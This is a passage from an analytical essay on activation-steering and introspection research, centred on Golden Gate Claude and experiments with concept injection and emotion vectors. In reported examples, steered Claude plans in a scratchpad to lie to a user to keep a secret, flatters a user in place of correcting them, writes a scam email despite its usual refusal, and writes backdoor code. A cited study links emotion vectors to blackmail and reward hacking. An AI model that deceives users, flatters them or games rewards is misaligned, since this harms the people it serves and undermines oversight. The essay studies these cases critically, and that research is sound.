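Detection also varies widely between concepts. In Gemma, injections of "trees" led to a report 97% of the time, while injections of "monuments" never did. The "monuments" result makes Golden Gate Claude's apparent failure to notice its condition less surprising, though one word's result in another model doesn't tell us how noticeable a bridge would be to Claude.

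### Apples

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But they named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

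Of the 4,733 times that Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models fell back on common, concrete and pleasant words, rather than the near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean", that we would expect if they had partial access to what the researchers injected.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model names the right concept, they argue, it does so because steering makes it talk about that concept. They support this with two further results. Right answers came later in the reply than wrong ones, as if the steering needed time to take effect. And when they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, before the reply began, the models named the right concept far less often.

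Lindsey agrees with part of this. He isn't surprised that a model talks about the injected concept once it has noticed one, and he suspects that the model made up the words it reported when he injected vectors without a known meaning. The remaining dispute is whether the concept's content plays any role in the model noticing the injection.

If Lederman and Mahowald are right, even a successful report shows less self-knowledge than it seems to. "I detect an injected thought about poetry" would combine a real signal that something is odd with a word that steering has made salient. The report would show that poetry is salient, which we already knew, but not that the model represents itself as thinking about poetry.

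### Is the model noticing its activations or just something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question the remaining signal as well. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state is unusual when there is an injection and normal when there isn't, so a model that can only tell that something is unusual would score just as well as one that can tell that someone has altered its activations.

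Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which only the prompt pushes the model towards a concept, with no injection into its activations. Four open models frequently classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. They infer that the models react to oddity in general.

Their standard for introspection requires a model to represent its own state as altered. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector passed a threshold would often be right, and the vector would cause the report, but the program wouldn't represent its own state at all as altered. They argue that even a perfect score in their experiment wouldn't prove that a model does. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, because no one outside Anthropic can inject anything into them.

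Gemma's circuit looks a lot like a sophisticated version of that threshold. It reacts to many directions and depends on chat training, but the published evidence shows features that respond to a disturbance and suppress the answer "no". Such a circuit can still be useful, just as a fire alarm is useful without understanding fires, but it can't show whether the model believes or wants something.

The answers also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected the concept only during an earlier turn and asked about it afterwards. Giving Qwen-32B an accurate text about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. With Llama 3.3 70B, a similar text lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reviews these problems, found no earlier study that combined all the necessary controls in one measurement.

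### False reports of having hands

Lederman and Mahowald's controls are directly relevant to the statement "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". They kept the style of Lindsey's prompt but asked about things that weren't true, such as whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands. When they injected a concept at layer 30 with a strength of 6, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

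The injected concepts came from a general list of nouns, so in most trials they had nothing to do with hands or cows. Evidently, a disturbance can lead a model to make a false statement about its own body when the prompt suggests such a statement, even if the disturbance contains no information about bodies, let alone the proposition that the model has one.

These rates were lower than the rate at which Qwen correctly reported an injection at the same layer, so Lederman and Mahowald still regard its detection there as real. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in *another* model as in itself, so its answers at those layers probably reflect a tendency to say yes to this type of prompt.

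A steered model's false description of itself is weak evidence that the model believes the description, even when the amplified concept is unrelated to that description. The steering may make the model more likely to accept whatever the question suggests.

### Reading the sentence correctly

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether a clamp gives the model a false belief about the *text*. If injecting "bread" works like hallucinating the word in the text, the model should have trouble reporting what is actually written there.

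He gave the models an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting that hung crookedly on the wall, and injected an unrelated concept only on that sentence's tokens. In one version he asked which word the model thought about while reading the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence. At intermediate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often name the injected word in the first version and copy the sentence exactly in the second. All the models did well above chance.

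This shows that a model can keep an accurate record of the words while a concept is amplified. But Lindsey suggests that copying a line may rely on early layers. If so, a model could copy "Add two cups of flour" correctly while later layers represent the recipe as one for a bridge. Golden Gate Claude's clamp was also active on every token and may have been stronger than the injection here. So the result makes it unlikely that moderate amplification gives a model a false belief about the wording, but it may still give the model a false belief about the subject.

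Lindsey also asked the models to write a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while *not* thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations matched the aquarium direction. The match was closer when he told them to think about aquariums, but it often stayed above the baseline when he told them not to. In Opus 4.1, the match disappeared by the final layer, whereas in all the Claude 3 models it persisted to the end, which Lindsey compares to a "motor impulse". So for Golden Gate Claude's generation of models, having a concept active may have been closer to being about to say it.

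### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey's experiment on intentions starts with the same request: the user asks which word the model thinks about when it reads the line about the painting. This time the researcher writes the model's answer, "bread", for it. This is called a *prefill*. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

Opus 4.1 typically apologized and said the word was an accident, which is right, because it hadn't chosen the word. Lindsey then reran the conversation with the vector for "bread" added on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer. This time the model said it had meant to say "bread". According to Anthropic, the model explained that it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the crooked painting. It then recognized that this explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

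He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, at strengths from 1 to 16, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the word. A reply that claimed the word and later retreated, like the one about bread, counted as claiming it. Disowning was significantly less common when the matching concept was injected within a certain range of layers. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other models showed it to some degree.

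Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Lindsey injected a random other concept on the same tokens, to check that it takes the matching concept and not just any disturbance. When he compared models, he measured the effect against this condition or the one without an injection, whichever had fewer apologies.
- When he injected the matching concept *after* the prefilled word, on the tokens of the user's question, it had no similar effect. Having bread prominent at the moment of answering is therefore not enough.
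- He also checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, so that the injection hadn't simply overwritten it.

Lindsey interprets the result to mean that the model compares the word in the transcript with what it had been about to say, which its earlier activations still encode, and accepts the word as its own if the two match. The result does show that the model doesn't judge only by rereading the words, because the words were the same in every condition.

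A less psychological possible explanation is that adding the "bread" concept to the tokens of the sentence about the painting makes that sentence seem related to bread. The model could then call the word intentional because it fits the sentence, without consulting any earlier plan. The first two controls don't exclude this, since a random concept wouldn't make "bread" fit and a later injection wouldn't change how the model represents the sentence. The model's ability to copy the line doesn't exclude it either. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention.

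The prefill effect was largest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. Injections about two-thirds of the way through were best at making the model name "bread" as the word on its mind, but they didn't make it accept a prefilled "bread". So a state can make the model say a word without making it claim to have meant that word. Lindsey takes this difference to mean that several narrow mechanisms are involved.

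Models can also disown a word for reasons unrelated to their intentions. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted answers that contradicted models' usual preferences, as if the models had written them. One model suspected that an answer wasn't its own because some spaces were missing after the punctuation, though it found the content plausible. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted answers in 9–35% of cases when asked, with no false alarms. In other cases, models drifted back to their usual view without comment, so a model that doesn't disown a statement hasn't necessarily accepted it.

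### What "I wanted to talk about the bridge" would be worth

If Golden Gate Claude had said it mentioned the bridge because it wanted to, that would not show that it did want to. In Lindsey's experiment, a model claimed to have intended a word that the researcher had written. Injecting the matching concept before the word was enough to produce this claim. Anthropic's clamp activated the bridge feature on every token before each reply, so it created the same kind of condition throughout the conversation.

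A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that before asking, we give a 10% chance to the model's having a desire to talk about the bridge, and that a model with this desire would admit to it 80% of the time. (All the numbers are invented.)

| How often a model *without* the desire would claim it | Chance of a desire after the claim |
|---|---|
| 5%, in an ordinary model | 64% |
| 60%, in a model with the concept amplified | 13% |

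The claim would be good evidence if it came from the ordinary model, but it is very weak evidence from the steered model, because the steering would produce the same words whether or not the claim was true.

The true rate for the bridge clamp is unknown and may be well below 60%. Lindsey's vectors came from models that were about to talk about a word, so they may imitate a plan better than the bridge feature does. He also asked about a single word, and a claim to have wanted something for a whole conversation is a larger claim. A steered model may still have the desire, but its own statement can't settle whether it does.

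Golden Gate Claude's claim that it was being whimsical closely resembles the made-up short story about bread. Lindsey's control could test whether such explanations count as evidence. Researchers would write some of the clamped model's remarks about the bridge for it, then ask whether it intended them. If it said it intended the planted remarks as readily as its own, its reports of wanting to talk about the bridge would be almost no evidence that it did.

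## Steering that changes a model's plans and choices

A steered model's own account of what it wants is poor evidence, so its plans and choices may be a better guide. We have few examples of either from Golden Gate Claude. In other cases, steering has had effects that look much more like a desire, and comparing them with Golden Gate Claude helps to identify what it lacked.

### A plan to keep a secret

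Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy or discreetness. The texts that activate it most include a line about black ops and another about blood that "must flow only in the shadows". When they clamped the feature to 5× its maximum activation and had Claude reason in a scratchpad before replying, it planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. Mowshowitz remarks in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* that the model had no other reason to lie.

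Under this clamp, Claude treated the secret as something to keep, and lied to keep it. If the clamp had worked the way the bridge clamp seems to have worked, Claude would have brought up secrets as a subject instead, perhaps with an anecdote about spies. A lie helps keep a secret only because of what the listener will then believe, so Claude's plan, unlike a stray mention of a bridge, connected an action with its expected effect on another person.

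Anthropic trains Claude to be honest, so the plan to lie also sacrifices something the model normally upholds. The secrecy clamp therefore appears to have produced both marks of a desire: a means to an outcome and a sacrifice for its sake.

This result supports only a tentative conclusion. As with the bridge, Templeton and colleagues present one example and don't report how often the behaviour occurs. Lying is also closely associated with secrecy in ordinary text, so a model in which secrecy was merely salient might lie as part of that theme. The evidence would be stronger if the clamped model used a means that isn't associated with secrecy, such as giving a long, truthful and boring answer to a related question until the user lost interest.

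### Flattery, scams and a labelled backdoor

Another clamp changed how Claude treated the user but not the topic of its reply. The user claimed to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asked for Claude's opinion. Normally, Claude replied that this was a well-known idiom that goes back at least to the 1800s. With a feature for sycophantic praise clamped to 5×, it called the saying brilliant, predicted that it would enter the annals of history, and added "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!"

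Both replies are about the saying, but the clamped one leaves out the fact that the user most needed to hear. Claude may have given up accuracy because it wanted to please. The clamp may instead have led Claude to accept a false claim about who invented the saying, since the reply refers to "your new saying". Or the clamp may only have made flattering language more likely, and a correction did not fit in such a reply. The texts that activate the feature most include film dialogue in which someone calls a man handsome, elegant and strong in a series of exclamations.

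A desire to please should also show up in tasks where Claude can't use flattering words. Researchers could have the clamped model grade a user's quiz with a single number, or play a simple game against the user. If it inflated the grade or lost on purpose, a stronger tendency to produce compliments would not explain the behavior.

Templeton and colleagues report other clamps that changed what Claude did, but these are less like desires than they seem. Claude normally refused when a user asked for an email requesting money. With a scam-email feature clamped at 10×, it wrote one that asked for $1,000,000 and pleaded dire circumstances. The user had already supplied the goal, so removing the refusal and providing the style would be enough to explain the change.

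Clamping a feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, made Claude write code that opened a port and sent the user's input to it. The code had helpful comments and variable names like "socket_backdoor", which a programmer trying to get a backdoor through review would avoid. Claude wrote a backdoor but apparently did nothing to conceal it, which it would need to be useful, so this result is closer to the bridge in the pretzel recipe than to the plan in the scratchpad.

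A steered model that behaves better or worse than before need not have a new goal, as another experiment illustrates. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this while the word is still in the conversation, but Claude claimed that it had. When they clamped a feature for openness and honesty, Claude gave an accurate answer. They got a similar result by clamping a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas at 2×. Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget it. The first result looks like a new desire to be honest, but a concept of inner conflict is not a wish to tell the truth. It may have made the problem with Claude's usual answer more salient, and Claude's existing training could then have led it to correct that answer.

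### Bliss, hostility and 64 activities

The most systematic evidence that steering can change a model's choices comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They looked for directions that represent emotions in the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later model than Golden Gate Claude.

To find them, the researchers had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions and removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral conversations. The result was an *emotion vector*, which they could use to detect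 an emotion concept or add to the stream to amplify it.

Next they wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from helpful and social to unsafe, and asked Claude which of two activities, labelled A and B, it would prefer. They started the answer with an opening bracket and checked whether the model scored "A" or "B" higher as the next token. They did this for 4,032 pairs, which is 64 × 63, the number of pairs when every two activities appear in both orders. Any general bias toward the letter A would then cancel out.

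Each activity received an Elo score based on the results. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a win raises a player's rating more if the opponent is strong. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

The emotion vectors were correlated with these preferences even without steering. The more Claude preferred an activity, the more closely its activations on the words describing it tended to match the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and the less closely the "hostile" vector (−0.74). These correlations alone don't show that the vectors influenced the choice.

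In the steering experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues split the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector on the words of the activities in one group, left the other group alone as a control, and then repeated the choices. They added each vector across the middle layers, at half the length of a typical stream vector. They chose 35 emotions, including some that went with liked activities and some with disliked ones.

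"Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity with a lead of $\Delta$ points should win a share of its contests equal to

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

An activity that gains 212 points on an evenly matched rival therefore goes from winning 50% of the time to about 77%, and one that loses 303 points falls to about 15%.

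These shifts are large for activities the model rates about equally, but they don't overturn its preferences as a whole. Fraud starts 791 points behind spreadsheets, so a gain of 212 would still leave it far behind. Individual activities may have moved by more or less than the average.

The effect also depended on which emotion the researchers added. Across the 35 vectors, the more strongly an emotion was associated with liked activities in the unsteered model, the more adding it raised the model's preference for the steered activities (a correlation of 0.85, or about 72% of the variance). Steering that merely confused the model would not be expected to produce this pattern.

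### An attractive option and a new want

Even so, a changed choice does not necessarily mean a new desire. Suppose a restaurant puts a better photograph of the soup on its menu and more people order it. The soup looks better to them, but their tastes are the same. Hunger, by contrast, is a state of the diner that makes every filling dish more attractive.

The emotion experiment resembles the photograph more than the hunger. Sofroniew and colleagues added "blissful" only on the words for certain activities, which may have led Claude to represent those activities as pleasant. If Claude already preferred pleasant activities, a changed belief about the options is enough to explain the shift in Elo. The shift alone can't distinguish this explanation from others, so the researchers also studied how steering affects the model's understanding of the options.

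Other results in the same study make the photograph comparison plausible. In 16 scenarios, a text describes two people with different emotions and then refers back to them. When the model reaches a word like "her", the vector for that person's emotion becomes active again in later layers, while activation for the other person's emotion stays low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently attaches emotions to the right people and retrieves them later. It could do the same with an activity that the researchers have marked as blissful.

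The bridge clamp could not mark one option in this way, because it holds the feature at the same strength on every token. In a simple model of choice, option A has a value $v_A$, option B has a value $v_B$, and the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

If steering adds $\delta$ to A alone, the difference becomes $v_A + \delta - v_B$. With two equal options and a $\delta$ of 1.22, the chance of A is again about 77%. If steering adds $\delta$ to both options, the two terms cancel and the model chooses as it did without steering.

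A uniform clamp can still create a preference, but only through a difference that already exists between the options. Hunger works this way. It is the same state whatever a person looks at, but it makes them favour food over a candle. For Golden Gate Claude to have a desire, later layers would have to combine the constant bridge signal with the content of each option and favour the options that serve some outcome involving the bridge. The emotion experiment shows that adding a vector to an option can change that option's rank, but not that adding a vector everywhere makes a model care about something new.

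It is also unclear what a neutral concept would do. "Blissful" and "hostile" already carry an evaluation, and a model trained on a lot of human writing has probably learned to connect them with wanting and avoiding. A bridge is neither good nor bad. Sofroniew and colleagues expect many of their findings about the structure and function of emotion representations to apply to other concepts, but one of their results suggests caution: the emotions that had little to do with Claude's preferences also tended to have little effect on them. Preferences among emotional options can't show whether a concept like an animal or a place can make a model accept a loss.

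Claude only said which activity it preferred and then did neither, so the paper describes these as *self-reported* preferences. It also finds that emotion vectors influence how often Claude engages in blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy. Blackmail, at least, is a means to a goal, but a person who becomes desperate may resort to it for a goal they had all along. The vectors could likewise affect the rate of blackmail by changing which means the model is ready to use, rather than its goals.

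### Did the steering just favour certain words?

A sceptic may think we don't need preferences to explain the model's choices. On this view, steering makes some words more likely, and the model picks an option that contains those words or stands out because of them. This would be the slot explanation of "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" applied to choosing an option instead of writing a sentence.

The emotion experiment answers this objection fairly well. The model responded with a letter, and "blissful" is no more related to A than to B. The letters also switched places, so even if steering made one letter more likely, that could not favour the steered activities overall.

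The fall of 303 points under "hostile" matters even more, because it shows that the content of the vector made a difference. At equal strength, one vector raised the chances of the steered activities and another lowered them. If steering had only drawn attention to an activity, we would expect any vector to raise its chances.

A subtler version of the objection is that a text predictor with a "blissful" signal on option B may continue with "B" because people in ordinary text usually choose the option the writer has described in glowing terms. It is unclear whether this competes with the preference explanation or describes how a language model comes to have preferences. It would help to test whether the preference affects what Claude does after it answers the question. If Claude picks spreadsheets and then has to do twice as much work to get them, a habit of completing multiple-choice questions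 probably wouldn't be enough to make it do the extra work.

The worry that steering just makes related words more likely is more serious for a topic like the bridge, and having the model answer with a letter is not enough to remove it. If only one option mentions the bridge, salience may favour that option. Both options should therefore name the bridge equally often and differ only in what they would bring about. Steering with random vectors of the same length would be another useful control, because it would show how much the choices change when the vector has no relevant content.

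### Did the model imitate someone with a plan?

A different objection to the secrecy example is that Claude learned from stories full of schemers, so a model steered towards secrecy may write what a schemer would think. Mowshowitz compares the way Claude talks to itself in the scratchpad to a voice-over "for a deeply dense audience", and people who really plan to deceive somebody seldom explain it so neatly.

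Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude in general as a character that the language model writes about, much as a novelist does. If that is right, the objection must be that the secrecy plan filled the scratchpad with suitable lines but controlled nothing afterwards. It isn't enough that the plan involved a character, because the ordinary Claude that helps with a spreadsheet is an imitation too. A character whose plans reliably determine what the system does would have desires in the functional sense, whatever we think of the model that writes it.

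Several controls could test whether the plan was idle. They apply to any steered model that writes its reasoning down:

- Keep the clamp on but take away the scratchpad. If Claude still conceals the same thing, the concealment doesn't depend on a villain's monologue.
- Write an honest plan into the scratchpad on the model's behalf. If Claude then answers honestly, the text was directing the answer, and the clamp's main contribution was to write that text.
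- Make the lie useless, for example by having the user mention that they have already seen the file. A model with something to protect should look for another way to protect it, while one that is reciting stock lines may simply tell the lie anyway.
- Ask an unsteered model to write the thoughts of a character with a secret, and compare how far each model goes to keep it.

None of these relies on the model's own report of what it intended. The third is the most demanding because it requires a change of means that the original scene would not supply.

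Researchers could also look for the steps of a plan in Claude's internal activity. In its 2026 research on a "global workspace", Anthropic describes a set of internal patterns in Claude that it calls the J-space. When Claude solves a problem in several steps, the intermediate steps appear there even if Claude doesn't write them out, and they causally contribute to its performance. In the secrecy case, researchers could check whether something like "the user would find out" is active before the lie, and whether removing it makes the lie disappear. If both were true, the lie would be hard to explain as mere imitation, but a thought that was active without affecting the reply would be consistent with that explanation.

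### A proposed test: is a visit worth a silence?

A test of Golden Gate Claude has to distinguish between a desire to mention the bridge, a desire for people to visit it, and salience alone, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation. The following test is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

A user tells Golden Gate Claude that they have a free afternoon in San Francisco and asks which shoes to pack. They add that they are contrary by nature, so they will spend the afternoon in a museum if the reply names the Golden Gate Bridge and walk across the bridge if it doesn't. Claude can then send either a draft that names the bridge or one that doesn't, and these options are labeled A and B. The drafts give equally good advice about shoes, both option descriptions contain the word "bridge", and the letters are swapped in half the trials.

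Choosing a letter matters here because the public model mentioned the bridge even after agreeing not to. If Claude wrote the reply about shoes itself, nobody could tell whether it had named the bridge on purpose or by accident.

One version is not enough, because a model might name the bridge whether it has a strong desire to mention it or no desire at all. In a second version, the user is keen on recommendations and will visit only if the reply names the bridge. In a third, the reply doesn't affect whether the user visits, but if it leaves the bridge out, the user will spend the next ten replies discussing the bridge.

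| What naming the bridge does | Desire to mention it | Desire for visits | Bare salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoils the visit | Names it | Leaves it out | Same rate in all versions |
| Secures the visit | Names it | Names it | Same rate in all versions |
| Gives up ten later replies about it | Leaves it out | No preference | Same rate in all versions |

The first two rows reveal a desire for visits, because only that desire should make Claude reverse its choice when the effect on the visit reverses. The third row separates a desire to mention the bridge from salience, since only the desire gives the model a reason to hold back once for the sake of ten later opportunities. (A desire to mention it *right now*, whatever comes later, would look like salience in this row, and the test can't rule that out.)

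Regular Claude needs the same test, because it may assume that a visitor to San Francisco would enjoy the bridge and choose accordingly to be helpful. Let $D$ be the rate of naming the bridge when this secures the visit, minus the rate when it spoils the visit. If regular Claude names the bridge in 60% of the first kind of trial and 40% of the second, its $D$ is 20 points. If the clamped model's rates are 90% and 15%, its $D$ is 75 points, and the clamp accounts for the extra 55. But if its rates are 85% and 80%, its $D$ is 5 points. The clamp has then made the model name the bridge more often, but made that choice depend less on the visit.

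The clamped model also has to understand the offer. Users complained that it misread their questions, and a model that overlooks the user's condition would choose at the same rate in every version, whether or not the clamp had created a desire. So the tester should first ask the model what the user will do after each draft, and weaken the clamp until the answers are right. As a further control, the tester could make the museum, instead of the bridge, the place that stands to gain a visitor. A clamp that makes Claude more eager to please tourists in general would raise $D$ there too.

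If Claude left the bridge out to secure a visit, the clamp could still be working. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Anthropic told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. Claude copied the sentence while "bridge" and "California" appeared in its J-space. A concept can therefore be active without appearing in the output, at least in a recent Claude. Claude 3 Sonnet may have been worse at keeping an active concept out of its output, which is another reason to begin with a letter. The tester could then let the model write its own reply. If it chose the draft without the bridge but then named the bridge in its reply, the choice would be evidence of an aim and the mention would be evidence of salience.

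The last step is to give the draft that leads to a visit increasingly serious drawbacks. It could recommend worse shoes, or sending it could lose Claude points in a quiz it is playing with the user. If a small drawback ends the preference, there was at most a faint inclination. If the clamped model keeps choosing that draft where regular Claude stops, and does so with drafts and drawbacks it hasn't seen before, "it wants people to visit the bridge" becomes a useful way to predict its behavior.

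Outsiders could try a version of this on Louapre's Llama, using the Eiffel Tower and a free afternoon in Paris. At the steering strength he found best, that model often failed to follow its instructions, so the question about what the user will do may be the hardest part.
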